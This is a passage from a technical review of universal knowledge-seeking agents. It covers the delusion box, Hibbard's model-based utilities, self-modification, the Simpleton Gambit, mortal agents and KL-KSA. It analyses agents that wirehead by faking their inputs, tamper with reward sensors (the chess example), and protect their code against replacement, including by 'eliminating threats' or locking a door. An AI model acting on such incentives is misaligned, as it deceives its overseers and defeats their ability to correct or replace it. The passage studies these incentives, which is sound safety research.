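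The moving horizon, which kept the agent from ever opening the sealed tape, causes more trouble here. Suppose m is 10 and the only thing left to learn is one digit, which the agent can read at any time. Reading it now and reading it nine steps from now give the same utility at step t + 10. At the next step the horizon has moved, so the agent faces the same choice. The definition breaks ties by alphabetical order, so if "fake the input" comes before "read the digit", the agent fakes its input forever and never reads the digit. This contradicts Statement 4. The statement is guaranteed only if the world always holds more than the agent can learn within its horizon, so that every wasted step lowers its utility. Ring and Orseau describe the inner environment as the more complex part, so they probably had such a world in mind. A discount function also removes the problem, as it did with the tape.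 Once nothing is left to learn, however, no version of the agent has a reason to stay out of the box.

Finally, the argument assumes a world without chance. According to Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), it holds only if the box cannot produce random output and the agent cannot already predict the inner environment. Ring and Orseau's box meets the first condition because it computes a function. If its programs could use a random number generator, the box would be as addictive as the fair coin of the previous section, and the agent could switch it on at any time. Orseau told Muehlhauser that such an addiction to noise could well be called self-delusion. The agent in Orseau et al. (2013) is immune to it. An agent that is an ordinary computer program would have a related weakness even without randomness, since it often cannot predict what its own code will print.

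### Is knowledge the only goal that resists the box?

Orseau gave Muehlhauser a short explanation of why knowledge cannot be faked. An agent cannot put new knowledge into its environment, because it already knows what it would be putting there. He added that knowledge-seeking may be the only non-trivial utility function with this property, though he was "not 100% sure". (A trivial one would be a utility that is the same for every history.)

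Any utility function that depends only on observations is vulnerable to the delusion box, because some sequence of observations scores highest and the agent can program the box to output it. To resist the box, a utility function must also depend on the agent's actions, which include the programs it gives the box and so show which observations it wrote itself. The knowledge-seeker's utility does this, because ρ(h) measures how many environments would have produced these observations given these actions.

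Hibbard had already proposed another utility function that does so. He introduces it with an example about his dogs. They are out of sight, but he is confident that they are in the kitchen, and he believes they are resting because he cannot hear them. He cares about their happiness, and he judges it by his mental model of the house rather than by what he currently sees. He would learn nothing about it from a film in which the dogs were happy, because he knows that films are make-believe.

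Formally, the agent uses its history to find the most probable model q of its environment, a program that may include chance events and that has internal variables. It then computes its utility as

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z), summed over all z,

where z is a possible history of the model's internal variables and u_q scores that history. The agent in effect asks how things probably stand in the world, given everything it has seen and done, and scores the answer.

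In one of Hibbard's two examples, the environment contains a single bit s, which keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new random value. At every step the agent bets on the next value of s and gets a utility of 1 if it is right. It normally sees s, but it can switch on a box that displays a bit of its own choice instead. With the box off, it knows the next value on three steps out of four and guesses on the fourth, so its average utility is (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. With the box always on, it has to guess every time and averages 0.5, so it leaves the box off. If the utility compared the bet with the displayed bit rather than with s, the agent could make the display match its bet and get 1 at every step.

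The agent needs a training period to learn that s differs from the display. It switches the box on for a step or two, then off, and the display returns to its earlier value. Something other than the display must have stored that value, so the agent's model needs a separate variable for s. The designer's specification, "the environment variable that is observed", then refers to that variable. Like the knowledge-seeker, the agent tries the box as part of learning how the world works.

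This is enough to refute the idea that only knowledge resists the box, at least in Hibbard's small worlds. But the reply does not show that every utility function computed on a model will resist it. Everitt and Hutter turned Hibbard's argument into a short theorem. They split the state of the world into an inner state and the setting of the sensors, and proved that if utility depends only on the inner state, the sensor setting drops out of the agent's expected utility. They also gave a counterexample for the case where it doesn't. A utility function can refer to a perfectly accurate model of the world and reward the agent for whatever value the tampered sensor reports. That is the reward-seeker again, and it wants the box as much as before. (They note that Hibbard considers his own functions different in spirit from theirs, though a similar argument seems to cover both.)

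The theorem by itself shows only that the agent has no incentive to tamper. Hibbard's agent stays out of the box because it needs to see s to bet well. It wants information as a means, whereas the knowledge-seeker wants it for its own sake, but both lose information when their inputs are faked.

An agent that has to learn its goal from a signal may also have a reason to tamper with that signal, as Everitt and Hutter illustrate with chess. The agent thinks there is a 2/3 chance that losing is bad (utility −1) and a 1/3 chance that losing is good (utility 1), and it will find out from a reward. If it avoids losing, it gets 0 under both hypotheses. But if it loses on purpose and also sets its reward sensor to 1, the evidence will indicate that losing is good, so it expects a utility of 1. This agent cares about the state of the board, but it still cheats because it can tamper with the evidence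 about what it should care about. Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to allow only actions after which the agent expects the same rewards as its beliefs about the goal predict. A guaranteed reward of 1 fails this test, because the agent believes it has only a 1/3 chance of getting that reward without tampering. Under this restriction, the agent values losing at −2/3 + 1/3 = −1/3, so it avoids losing.

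Hibbard's approach also requires more from the designer than Orseau's does. The designer must describe the thing that matters, whether it is a bit or a dog, well enough for the description to match something in a model that the agent has yet to learn. The match may fail, and Hibbard accepts that the method will not work in arbitrary environments. A designer who knows nothing about the environment cannot even write such a utility function. The model must also be accurate, although Hibbard says that an agent with a bad model has more immediate problems than wireheading, such as harming itself by mistake.

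A weaker version of Orseau's claim therefore still holds. Knowledge-seeking resists the box in any deterministic world with enough left to learn, even if the designer knows nothing about that world. None of the rival goals discussed here can do this, though nobody has proved that no such rival exists. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to all continuous utility functions on histories, roughly those where events far enough in the future make almost no difference. It treats both Orseau's and Hibbard's proposals as special cases and proves that an optimal policy always exists. Whether that policy uses a delusion box depends on the utility function.

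Hibbard objects that the knowledge-seeker's goal is too specialized to be of much use, since people will want agents that do other things. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, he nevertheless suggests that −ρ(h) could drive his own agent during training, until the agent has a good enough model of the world to switch to the utility function its designers intended. But the worlds in his examples contain chance events, so during training the agent would also gain utility from observing noise.

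## Agents that can rewrite their own code (2011)

The delusion box gives an agent control over its inputs but not over the program that makes its decisions. Orseau told Muehlhauser that assuming this program can't be changed is fairly safe only while we treat the skull as unbreakable and the brain as immune to ageing, drugs and heat. Even under that assumption, an agent can foresee a kind of death. If an anvil is about to crush its sensors and motors, it can predict that it will receive no more observations and that its actions will have no more effect. Source code is easier to alter than a brain, so artificial agents are more exposed, and Orseau expected future AIs to face a huge number of attempts to modify them.

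In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) gave universal agents access to their own code. It is the first paper in the conference volume *Artificial General Intelligence*, edited by Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks (2011), and the delusion-box paper follows it. Orseau and Ring received the Solomonoff AGI Theory Prize at the conference.

### The code and the oracle that runs it

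A universal agent is incomputable, so it cannot simply be a program on a computer. Orseau and Ring split it into two parts. The code c is a text of perhaps tens of kilobytes that exists in the real world, where it can be affected by events. The executor is an imaginary oracle that runs any code instantly, even if the computation is infinite. At each step, the executor runs the current code on the history to get a pair ⟨a, c⟩, which contains the next action and the code to run at the next step.

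The initial code chooses the pair with the highest value, where

v(h, ⟨a, c⟩) = Σ ρ(o | ha) · [w(t, |h′|) · u(h′) + v(h′, c(h′))], summed over all observations o,

and h′ is the history h followed by a and o. In words, the agent imagines taking action a and installing code c. It weights each possible observation by its probability and adds up the utility of the resulting history and the value of what follows. The new code c chooses the later actions, but the current code scores them, with its own ρ, u and w. A knowledge-seeker that considers turning itself into a prediction-seeker therefore asks how much a prediction-seeker would happen to learn.

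With this rule the agent has no reason to make itself worse. It may never need to change its code, because it can already take whatever actions another program would take. Orseau and Ring argue on these grounds, without a full proof, that the self-modifying agent is optimal by its own standards. Everitt et al. (2016) concluded in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates its consequences and judges the future by its current utility function. The formula above meets both conditions.

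### The Simpleton Gambit

If the environment can read the agent's code, the agent cannot always do as well by imitating another program as by rewriting itself into that program. Observations can then depend on the agent's code as well as its actions, so an environment can reward a simple program but not a clever one that behaves identically.

Orseau and Ring turn this into a dilemma. A famous scientist whom you trust completely offers you an operation that will make you forever happy, all-knowing or immortal, but also as intelligent as a stone. There is a small chance that it will go wrong. In the formal version, called the Simpleton Gambit, each agent gets an offer designed to tempt it. To accept, it must install a "simpleton", a program that takes action 0 at every step and never changes itself again. P(G) is the posterior weight of the environment in which the offer is genuine.

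| Agent | What the environment gives a simpleton | Agent that knows the environment | Learning agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward-seeking | Reward 1 at every step | Accepts | Accepts once P(G) > 1/(2 − r̄) |
| Goal-seeking | The goal, if there is no other way to reach it | Accepts | Accepts once P(G) > 1/2 |
| Prediction-seeking | Easily predictable observations, where others get complex ones | Accepts | Unclear |
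| Knowledge-seeking | Highly complex observations, where others get simple ones | Accepts | Accepts once little else is left to learn |
| Survival | No offer is possible | Refuses | Refuses |

The reward-seeker faces the same inequality as with the delusion box, so its threshold is the same, where r̄ is again its ordinary average reward. But if the agent accepts and has been deceived, it may be stuck with action 0 in a world that gives no reward. Orseau and Ring conclude that no reward-seeker can be optimal in every environment, because one that always refuses loses out when the offer is genuine, and one that ever accepts may get stuck without reward.

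The gambit also breaks the usual test of optimality, which compares the agent with an informed twin that has the same history. An agent that turns itself into a simpleton at the first step passes this test, since its twin has become a simpleton too and both take action 0 forever. Orseau and Ring instead count every later mistake against the agent, comparing it with a twin that keeps its code. They call this notion informal and say they found no definition without problems.

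The prediction-seeker is hard to tempt because it makes only a limited number of errors. To be confident that the offer is genuine, it must know its environment well, and by then it may already predict well enough without the operation.

### Why the knowledge-seeker accepts

To show that the knowledge-seeker will modify itself, Orseau and Ring suppose that it keeps refusing. As it explores, the weight it can still remove from its list of environments without modifying itself falls below any small number ε. If environments weighing more than ε still disagree about what a simpleton would see, only becoming a simpleton can rule out that much weight, so the agent modifies itself.

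Suppose the agent has reached this point, and half of the remaining weight belongs to a hoax environment in which the simpleton sees only zeros. The other half is spread evenly over eight environments, each of which would show the simpleton a 1 followed by a different three-digit binary number. Scale the remaining weight to 1. The agent learns nothing by refusing, so its utility stays at −1. Accepting gives an expected utility of −(1/4 + 8/256) ≈ −0.28.

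The agent would accept even if the hoax had 99% of the weight, because discovering a hoax also counts as learning. Accepting would still give about −0.98. A reward-seeker that earns 0.5 per step and expects nothing from a hoax would need better than even odds that the offer was genuine. The knowledge-seeker would still postpone the operation while it could learn much with its intelligence intact, for the same reason that it pressed the lamp's button before risking the trap.

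The agent accepts the change into a simpleton because its utility, −ρ(h), depends only on the history, and the simpleton's history would have taught the original agent a great deal. The simpleton computes no probabilities and rules out no environments, but the utility is the same whether or not anything capable of understanding the history still exists. For a knowledge-seeker to end up knowing things, its utility would have to depend on its code as well.

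### A utility that refers to the code

The survival agent has such a utility, which is 1 at every step where its code is the original code and 0 otherwise. Nobody can offer it the gambit, because it would have to change its code to accept, and it gets utility only when its code is the original.

Orseau and Ring have the impression that sufficiently complex agents accept the gambit, and that agents with simpler behaviour, such as the prediction-seeker and the survival agent, are harder to pressure. But the survival agent's immunity seems to have little to do with simplicity, because any utility function that gives the lowest score to every history with altered code would make an agent immune, however complicated the function was otherwise.

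### When the environment can write the code

In the first model, the environment can put pressure on the agent, but only the agent decides what its next code will be. The second half of Ring and Orseau's delusion-box paper removes this protection by placing the code in the inner environment, which can overwrite it. The agent's action ⟨d, aᵉ, c′⟩ consists of a program for the delusion box, an ordinary action, and a proposal for its next code. The observation ⟨o″, c⟩ consists of what the agent sees and the code that the oracle will actually run next. The environment may install the proposal c′ or something else.

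The fully modifiable agent takes the action with the highest value, where

v(h, a) = Σ ρ(o | ha) · [w(t, |h′|) · u(h′) + v(h′, c(h′))], summed over all observations o = ⟨o″, c⟩.

This formula is nearly the same as the previous one, except that c comes from the observation instead of the action. The agent has to predict its successor, much as it predicts the rest of the environment, and can influence it only through its actions. If the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that a technician will replace it with a simpleton, it gives 10% of the weight to futures in which the simpleton makes the decisions. Ring and Orseau call an agent mortal when it can lose its code in this way.

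The survival agent can now lose its code, so it gains from exploring, since it can avoid dangers better if it understands its world. But according to Statement 5, it will stop exploring in some environments. Ring and Orseau describe one with two actions. Action 1 is safe, while action 0 makes the environment delete the agent's code for one step and restore it at the next. The agent loses one unit of utility each time it tries action 0, just as AIXI lost a payment each time it pulled the right lever. The proof uses the same technique Orseau used for AIXI. After some point, the agent never tries action 0 again, so it won't find out if the environment changes later.

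In the environment as described, this caution does not reduce the agent's utility, because action 1 already gives the highest possible utility. The caution is harmful in a variant where, after the last test, action 0 stops being harmful and starts to reveal the way to a shelter, and much later a storm destroys the code of every agent outside it. The survival agent dies in this variant because it is too cautious to take action 0 and so never learns how to reach the shelter.

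### How a reward-seeker becomes a survivor

Ring and Orseau's Statement 6 is that the optimal reward-seeker with a delusion box is equivalent to the optimal survival agent, where "optimal" means that the agent knows its environment. They prove the equivalence for a special case with two conditions.

1. The agent's code can only be the original or a simpleton, and the simpleton always programs the box to output 0.
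2. The observation has room for everything the inner environment sends, including the true reward. The agent can therefore overwrite its reward signal and still see the world.

An intact agent programs the box to print a reward of 1 at every step, so intact code implies reward 1. A simpleton always gets 0, so reward 1 implies intact code. The two agents therefore have the same utility at every step, and since their horizons are the same, they choose the same actions.

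Suppose both agents look ten steps ahead and can choose between two jobs. The safe job gives a reward of 0.5 per step. The dangerous job gives 0.9, but at every step there is a 5% chance, before the reward arrives, that somebody replaces the agent's code with the simpleton. In the dangerous job, the agent survives an expected 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 7.6 steps. A reward-seeker without a box expects a total reward of about 6.9 from the dangerous job and 5 from the safe one, so it takes the dangerous job. With a box, the jobs' rewards no longer matter. The reward-seeker then expects 7.6 from the dangerous job and 10 from the safe one, exactly as the survival agent does, so it takes the safe job.

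Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to assume that the learning reward-seeker behaves similarly and becomes identical in the limit. This is doubtful as a general claim. Orseau had already proved that a reward-seeker with a static prior may stop exploring and never come close to the version that knows its environment, and Statement 5 describes the same problem for survival agents. The two learners could stop exploring at different points, with different beliefs about what is dangerous.

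The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker must replace their whole observation to benefit from the box, which leaves them unable to watch for threats. The reward-seeker does not face this conflict. Ring and Orseau expect the goal-seeker either to pursue its goal without the box or to reach a safe state before using it, perhaps "by hiding, by eliminating threats, or by negotiating with the environment".

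Ring and Orseau change the simpleton for the prediction-seeker, which might prefer to become the one from Statement 6 because that one would see only zeros. The new simpleton sets the box to pass on the inner environment's real output, which is complex and leads to many errors, so the agent prefers to stay intact. Whether an agent tries to survive thus depends on what the environment would turn it into.

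### Statement 7

In Statement 7, Ring and Orseau claim that the optimal knowledge-seeking agent "cannot be reduced to a survival agent". They argue this using a related agent, the surprise-seeker, which gets a utility of 1 whenever its input differs from its prediction. Like the knowledge-seeker, the surprise-seeker cannot satisfy itself with the delusion box. Ring and Orseau also assume that a modified agent receives only the predictable input 0.

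Reducing this agent to a survival agent would require the same two implications as in Statement 6, but only one of them holds. If the agent is surprised, it must be intact, because a modified agent sees only zeros. But an intact agent may be looking at something it can predict, in which case it isn't surprised. (The arrows in the printed argument are the wrong way round, but the explanation is clear.) To be surprised, the agent must therefore stay intact and also find something it doesn't know.

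In a deterministic world, the second implication could not hold for long anyway, because an agent that predicts well can be wrong only a limited number of times. A survival agent's utility, by contrast, can stay at 1 forever.

The step from the surprise-seeker to the knowledge-seeker is informal. The knowledge-seeker's utility is −ρ(h), which depends on everything learned so far and not on whether the latest input was a surprise. Agents with different utility functions may also behave alike in many worlds, so a complete argument needs a world in which these two act differently. Suppose the only thing left to learn is three binary digits in a sealed ledger. A machine will open the ledger once, show the digits, and then permanently replace the agent's code with a simpleton's. The knowledge-seeker's utility would rise from −1 to −1/8 and stay there, because no later observation can make a ruled-out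 environment possible again. With a discount function, it opens the ledger at once. The survival agent never opens it, and neither does the reward-seeker with a box.

The implication that holds depends on the assumption about zeros, which the Simpleton Gambit violates. In the Gambit, the simpleton receives the complex observations and the intact agent the simple ones, so staying intact is not necessary for learning more. Nothing in the second model excludes such an environment. This makes Statement 7 easier to defend, since the knowledge-seeker then differs from the survival agent in both directions. But it fits poorly with Ring and Orseau's conclusion that the knowledge-seeker behaves in accordance with its design and may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence. An agent that gives up its intelligence for complex data does follow its design if it was designed to maximize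 −ρ(h), but few designers would want that behavior.

### Survival as a means

The knowledge-seeker protects its code whenever intact code will help it learn. Suppose it can read one binary digit per step and counts its utility ten steps from now. Somebody will replace it with a simpleton after four steps unless it spends one step locking a door. If there are ten digits, it can read four without locking the door, for a utility of −1/16, or nine if it locks the door, for −1/512, so it locks the door. If there are only four digits, it can read them all before it is replaced and gains nothing from locking the door. A survival agent locks the door in both cases.

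Ring and Orseau say that the threat of death makes the knowledge-seeker "somewhat more timorous". A patient agent with twenty other digits to read will leave the sealed ledger until last, whereas it could open the ledger at any time if the machine were harmless. While it has much left to learn, the agent has reason to protect itself by the same methods that Ring and Orseau list for the goal-seeker, including eliminating threats. This reason weakens only as the agent runs out of things to learn.

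How timid the agent is also depends on how the model treats death. In Ring and Orseau's model, the history continues after the agent loses its code, so the agent keeps the utility of what it had learned. The probabilities in AIXI's mixture need not sum to 1, and in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) instead interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. They found that shifting the rewards can change an agent from suicidal to self-preserving. The knowledge-seeker's utility, −ρ(h), is never positive, so if death ended the history and counted as 0, dying would score better than anything the agent could learn, and the timid agent would become suicidal.

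## Information gain in noisy worlds: KL-KSA (2013)

The 2011 agent counts any improbable observation as a discovery, which works only where nothing happens by chance. In a noisy world, improbable observations take no effort to obtain. Orseau told Muehlhauser that the agent may therefore mistake noise for information and stare at a detuned television screen forever.

Shannon-KSA is strongly attracted to random noise. If a screen has 100,000 dots that each turn black or white at random in every frame, Shannon-KSA values every frame at 100,000 bits. Square-KSA has the same weakness, because no experiment with two outcomes scores higher than a fair coin flip.

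Orseau et al. presented a repaired agent, KL-KSA, at a conference in October 2013. It works for any countable class of environments, meaning one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the environments may involve chance. They were most interested in the class of all computable stochastic environments, which includes fair coins, loaded dice and televisions showing static.

### Scoring a change of belief

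"KL" stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. KL-KSA applies it to its own beliefs before and after an observation. If the history grows from h to h′, the information gain is

IG = Σ w(ν | h′) · log₂ [w(ν | h′) / w(ν | h)], summed over all environments ν.

The term in square brackets is the factor by which the weight of ν has changed. An agent that starts with eight equally likely environments and ends up certain of one has gained log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The gain is never negative, and it is 0 if an observation leaves every weight unchanged, however improbable the observation.

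In his thesis, Leike instead defines the gain as the entropy of the agent's beliefs before the observation minus their entropy afterwards. The two definitions can disagree about a single observation. Suppose an agent gives 90% to one environment and 10% to another, and then sees something that has probability 0.1 in the first and 0.9 in the second. Its beliefs move to 50% each, which raises their entropy from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, so by Leike's definition the agent has lost 0.53 bits. By the Kullback–Leibler definition it has gained 0.74 bits, which seems closer to the ordinary idea that people learn something when they find out they were too sure. The agent behaves the same way under either definition, because it acts on expected gains, and the two expectations are equal (0.21 bits in this case).

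KL-KSA plans over its horizon just as AIXI does, but adds up expected bits of information instead of expected reward. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) notes that, in implementation, knowledge-seeking agents differ from a Bayesian reward-seeker only in their utility functions. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) puts KL-KSA in one family with the 1995 learner of Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber. It writes KL-KSA's value as the mutual information between future sensor readings and the parameters that define an environment, which is the average number of bits the readings reveal about the parameters.

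### Entropy minus noise

The formula for a single observation doesn't yet show why KL-KSA ignores static. For that, one has to average over the observations that an action may produce. By Bayes' rule, an observation o after action a multiplies the weight of ν by ν(o | ha)/ξ(o | ha), so an environment gains weight if it predicted o better than the mixture did. Putting this factor into the definition and averaging over o gives

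expected gain = Σ w(ν | h) · KL(ν, ξ), summed over all environments ν,

where KL(ν, ξ) is the divergence of ν's prediction for the next observation from the mixture's prediction. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* credits this form to Lattimore. Each divergence is a sum of terms ν(o | ha) · log₂ [ν(o | ha)/ξ(o | ha)]. Splitting the logarithm of the fraction into two logarithms turns the whole expression into

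expected gain = (entropy of the mixture's prediction) − Σ w(ν | h) · (entropy of ν's prediction).

Shannon-KSA maximizes the first term alone. The second term is the uncertainty due to noise, which would remain on average even if the agent knew its environment. Subtracting it leaves the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the environment. In a deterministic class the second term is zero, so the two agents maximize the same quantity.

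Suppose there are two equally likely environments and two actions. Action A tosses a fair coin in both environments. Action B always gives 0 in the first and tosses a fair coin in the second.

| | Action A | Action B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of 0 in the first environment | 1/2 | 1 |
| Probability of 0 in the second environment | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Probability of 0 in the mixture | 1/2 | 3/4 |
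| Entropy of the mixture's prediction, in bits | 1 | 0.81 |
| Average noise, in bits | 1 | 0.5 |
| Expected information gain, in bits | 0 | 0.31 |

Shannon-KSA picks A because 1 bit is more than 0.81. It will pick A at every later step and never find out which environment it is in. Square-KSA also picks A, since −0.5 is greater than −0.625. KL-KSA picks B.

Updating the beliefs directly gives the same 0.31. If B gives 0, which happens with probability 3/4, the weights become 2/3 and 1/3, and the gain is

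2/3 · log₂(4/3) + 1/3 · log₂(2/3) ≈ 0.08 bits.

If B gives 1, the first environment is ruled out, so the second has all the weight and the gain is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The average gain is 0.75 · 0.08 + 0.25 · 1 ≈ 0.31 bits.

A single 0 gives little information, so the agent tries B again. The expected total information gain after 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 tries is 0.31, 0.55, 0.72, 0.90 and 0.99 bits. It approaches 1 bit but never exceeds it, because the agent starts with only 1 bit of uncertainty about which of two equally likely environments is the true one. Shannon-KSA would have counted 10 bits after ten coin tosses.

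The subtraction also protects KL-KSA from a delusion box that contains a random number generator, which the 2011 agent would have kept using. Once the agent knows that it has such a box and asks for random digits, every environment on its list gives the same fair-coin prediction. The entropy of the mixture's prediction then equals the entropy of the noise, so the gain is zero.

### Checking whether the static is only static

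Orseau et al. state that their agent does not consider noise to be information. KL-KSA may still pay attention to a detuned television at first, because it has to find out that the television is detuned.

Suppose the agent can also watch a screen that shows one binary digit per step. It assigns 99% probability to the digits being noise and 1% to a small program computing them from one of about a million (2^20) equally likely starting numbers, each of which produces a different stream. The agent considers 0 and 1 equally likely for the next digit, so its prediction has an entropy of 1 bit. Subtracting the noise term of 0.99 bits leaves an expected gain of about 0.01 bits per step from watching. Action B offers far more at first, so the agent begins with B.

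If B keeps giving 0, the agent becomes more certain that it is in the first environment, and it expects to learn less from each further try. After nine zeros, it expects the next try to yield about 0.009 bits. An agent that looks one step ahead then turns to the screen. Every digit rules out about half of the remaining starting numbers, and if the digits are noise, probably no starting number fits after 25 digits. Once none fits, the agent knows that the digits are noise and that watching them yields no information, so it goes back to B for the remaining fractions of a bit.

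Orseau probably had this kind of alternation in mind when he said that the new agent would not be a "monomaniac". He expected it to return eventually to a source it had left, though he qualified this with "it seems". Shannon-KSA would never have tried B in this example, because it values the screen at about 1 bit per digit, however long it has been watching, and B at only 0.81.

### One coin, two descriptions

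The drawback of subtracting the noise is that KL-KSA's choices depend partly on how the agent divides its uncertainty between not knowing which environment it is in and chance within that environment. Nothing the agent can observe determines the correct division. Shannon-KSA avoids this problem because its choices depend only on what the mixture predicts.

A coin under a cup can be described in two ways. The first description has two equally likely deterministic environments, one where the coin already shows heads and one where it already shows tails. The second has a single environment, which tosses the coin when the agent lifts the cup and leaves it alone afterwards. Both descriptions give the same probabilities for every sequence of actions and observations, but an agent using the first expects to gain 1 bit of information from lifting the cup, while an agent using the second expects to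 gain 0. An agent that gives half its weight to the tossed coin and a quarter to each of the fixed coins expects to gain 0.5 bits, and after it looks, the tossed coin still has half the weight.

The two descriptions may differ about a real fact, whether the coin had already landed. Even so, the value KL-KSA puts on settling such facts depends on its prior, and no experiment could correct the prior on this point. The same holds for the wall of 1,000 arbitrary digits that Shannon-KSA valued at 1,000 bits. KL-KSA could value it at anywhere from 0 to 1,000 bits, depending on how much weight its prior gives to walls with particular inscriptions and how much to a wall whose digits appear at random when somebody first reads them. The universal prior favors the random wall, so the agent would not care much about the inscription. Most people would probably agree with it, but this agreement is a by-product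 of measuring simplicity by program length.

### Predicting the results of actions it never takes

The main theorem about KL-KSA doesn't have this ambiguity because it concerns predictions. Orseau et al. prove that KL-KSA eventually learns to predict what would follow even from actions it never tries. AIXI, which pulls the left lever forever, has no such guarantee about the right lever.

A short proof works for geometric discounting and a prior with finite entropy. Write V(π, h) for the information gain that the agent expects from policy π after history h, with the gain at the next step counted in full, the gain one step later multiplied by γ, the one after that by γ², and so on. KL-KSA follows the policy π* with the highest V. The prior entropy is

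H = Σ w(ν) · log₂ (1/w(ν)), summed over all environments ν.

1. The expected gain from an observation equals the expected fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs. Entropy starts at H and can't go below zero. So over its whole life, the agent can't expect to gain more than H bits in total, whatever policy it follows.
2. Let R(h) be the total gain, without discounting, that the agent still expects from its own behavior after history h. The expected gains of all steps add up to a finite sum, so the part that comes after step t shrinks to zero as t grows. This makes the average of R over all histories of length t go to zero. The agent also never expects R to rise at the next step, and with this property R goes to zero along the actual history too, with probability 1. Discounting only makes gains smaller, so V(π*, h) is at most R(h) and goes to zero with it.
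3. KL-KSA's own policy is the best one by its own estimate. So V(π, h) is at most V(π*, h) for every policy π, and all of these values go to zero together. After enough time, the agent expects to learn almost nothing from any course of action, including those that it never takes.
4. The gain that the agent expects from following π for m steps is at most V(π, h)/γ^(m−1). By the divergence formula, now applied to m observations at once, this gain is also the posterior-weighted average of the divergences KL(ν, ξ). No divergence is negative, so the single term that belongs to the true environment μ can't exceed the whole sum. Therefore KL(μ, ξ) ≤ V(π*, h) / (γ^(m−1) · w(μ | h)).
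5. Pinsker's inequality turns a small divergence into a small error. If the divergence between two distributions is D bits, the probabilities they give to any event differ by at most √(0.35 · D).
6. Step 2 holds with probability 1 according to the mixture, and the agent lives in μ. But the mixture gives every event at least w(μ) times the probability that μ gives it, so an event that is impossible under the mixture is impossible under μ too. The posterior weight of μ also stays away from zero. In the true environment, the chance that it ever falls to 1/c of its prior value is at most 1/c. So the right-hand side in step 4 goes to zero, and the error in step 5 follows.

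Suppose γ is 0.99, the optimal policy's remaining value is 0.0001 bits, and the true environment has a posterior weight of 1/4. The agent's probability for any event within the next 50 steps is wrong by at most 1.5 percentage points, whatever policy it follows.

The sixth step uses the posterior weight of the true environment in place of the fixed lower bound on the history's probability that the deterministic theorem relied on. If the world contains a coin, the probability of the history falls towards zero, but it falls equally fast under the true environment and every other environment that contains the coin, so the posterior weight of the true environment does not shrink with it. Unlucky observations can still reduce this weight, but the chance of that is bounded, which is enough for the proof.

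The proof also shows that the agent is optimal by its own standard, even in noisy worlds. The agent's estimate of how much a policy would teach it is at least w(μ | h) times what the policy would actually teach it in μ, and these estimates go to zero. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) states the older result that Shannon-KSA and KL-KSA are both strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments.

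The proof also shows that, under the agent's own beliefs, the expected number of steps at which V(π*, h) exceeds a small number ε is at most H/((1 − γ) · ε). With H = 10 bits and the numbers above, that is ten million steps. In a particular true environment μ, the bound is larger by a factor of 1/w(μ), which makes it useless for complicated environments. These steps also don't have to come first, so V could stay at or below ε for a billion steps before exceeding it.

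### When the prior entropy is infinite

The first step of the proof fails if H is infinite, as it is for the plain universal prior. Suppose the n-th environment in a series spells out the number n on a screen and has a weight proportional to 1/(n · (log n)²), starting from n = 2. The weights have a finite sum, but the n-th contributes roughly 1/(n · log n) to the entropy, and these contributions sum to infinity. Because the rule that produces the weights is computable, the universal prior gives each environment at least a fixed fraction of its weight, so the prior's entropy is also infinite.

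An agent with this prior can still choose between plans. If the set of possible observations at each step is finite, the expected information gain per step is bounded (at most 8 bits for 256 observations), and discounting keeps every total finite. This is consistent with the claim of Orseau et al. that KL-KSA works for arbitrary countable classes and priors. The convergence proof above, however, requires a finite H.

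For the universal case, Orseau et al. use a prior "based on" Solomonoff's, and a small change to the weights is enough to make the entropy finite. One way is to divide each environment's weight, 2^(−K(ν)), by K(ν), the length of its shortest program, and rescale. An environment whose shortest program is 1,000 bits long has its weight divided by 1,000, as if the program were about 10 bits longer. Before the change, each environment contributed about K(ν) · 2^(−K(ν)) to the entropy. Afterwards it contributes little more than 2^(−K(ν)), and these contributions have a finite sum. Every computable environment keeps a positive weight, which is the only other property the proof requires of the prior.

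The prior entropy is thus the agent's estimate, before it observes anything, of how much it could ever learn. If this is finite, KL-KSA expects its reward to run out eventually, whereas Shannon-KSA expects more reward as long as it can keep tossing a coin.

### Why the horizon matters

The second step of the proof assumes that the agent will later carry out the plan it is making now. Geometric discounting guarantees this because the relative weights of any two future steps never change. Leike and *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* instead give the agent a finite horizon, counting information up to a step m that may depend on the current step. If m moves ahead as the agent does, the agent may keep revising its plan.

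The sealed tape that defeated the 2011 agent, which grows by one digit per step until the agent opens it, can defeat KL-KSA in the same way. The prior entropy stays finite if the digits become easier to guess, so that the first is worth 1 bit, the second 1/2, the third 1/4, and so on. An agent that always counts the information it will have ten steps from now gains a little by waiting at every step, so it never opens the tape. Its estimate of the best plan approaches 2 bits, while its actual information gain is zero. Step 2 requires the estimate to be no larger than the actual gain. With geometric discounting at γ = 0.9, the agent opens the tape after the third digit, because waiting for the fourth would lose a tenth of the 1.75 bits already on the tape and add only 0.125.

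### What "avoids inescapable traps" means

Orseau et al. also show that KL-KSA avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. If the environments on the agent's list all predict the same things inside a trap, the expected gain there is zero at every step, so any other action from which the agent might learn something scores higher.

The new utility matters most when a trap contains noise. Suppose the agent with the two equally likely environments can only try action B again or enter a room that locks behind it forever, where a screen shows one random bit per step. With γ = 0.9, the room is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 bits to Shannon-KSA. Trying B at every step is worth less than 6 bits, of which 5 come from the noise in B and at most 1 from learning, so Shannon-KSA enters the room. For KL-KSA, the room is worth 0 and trying B is worth about 0.84 bits, so it stays outside.

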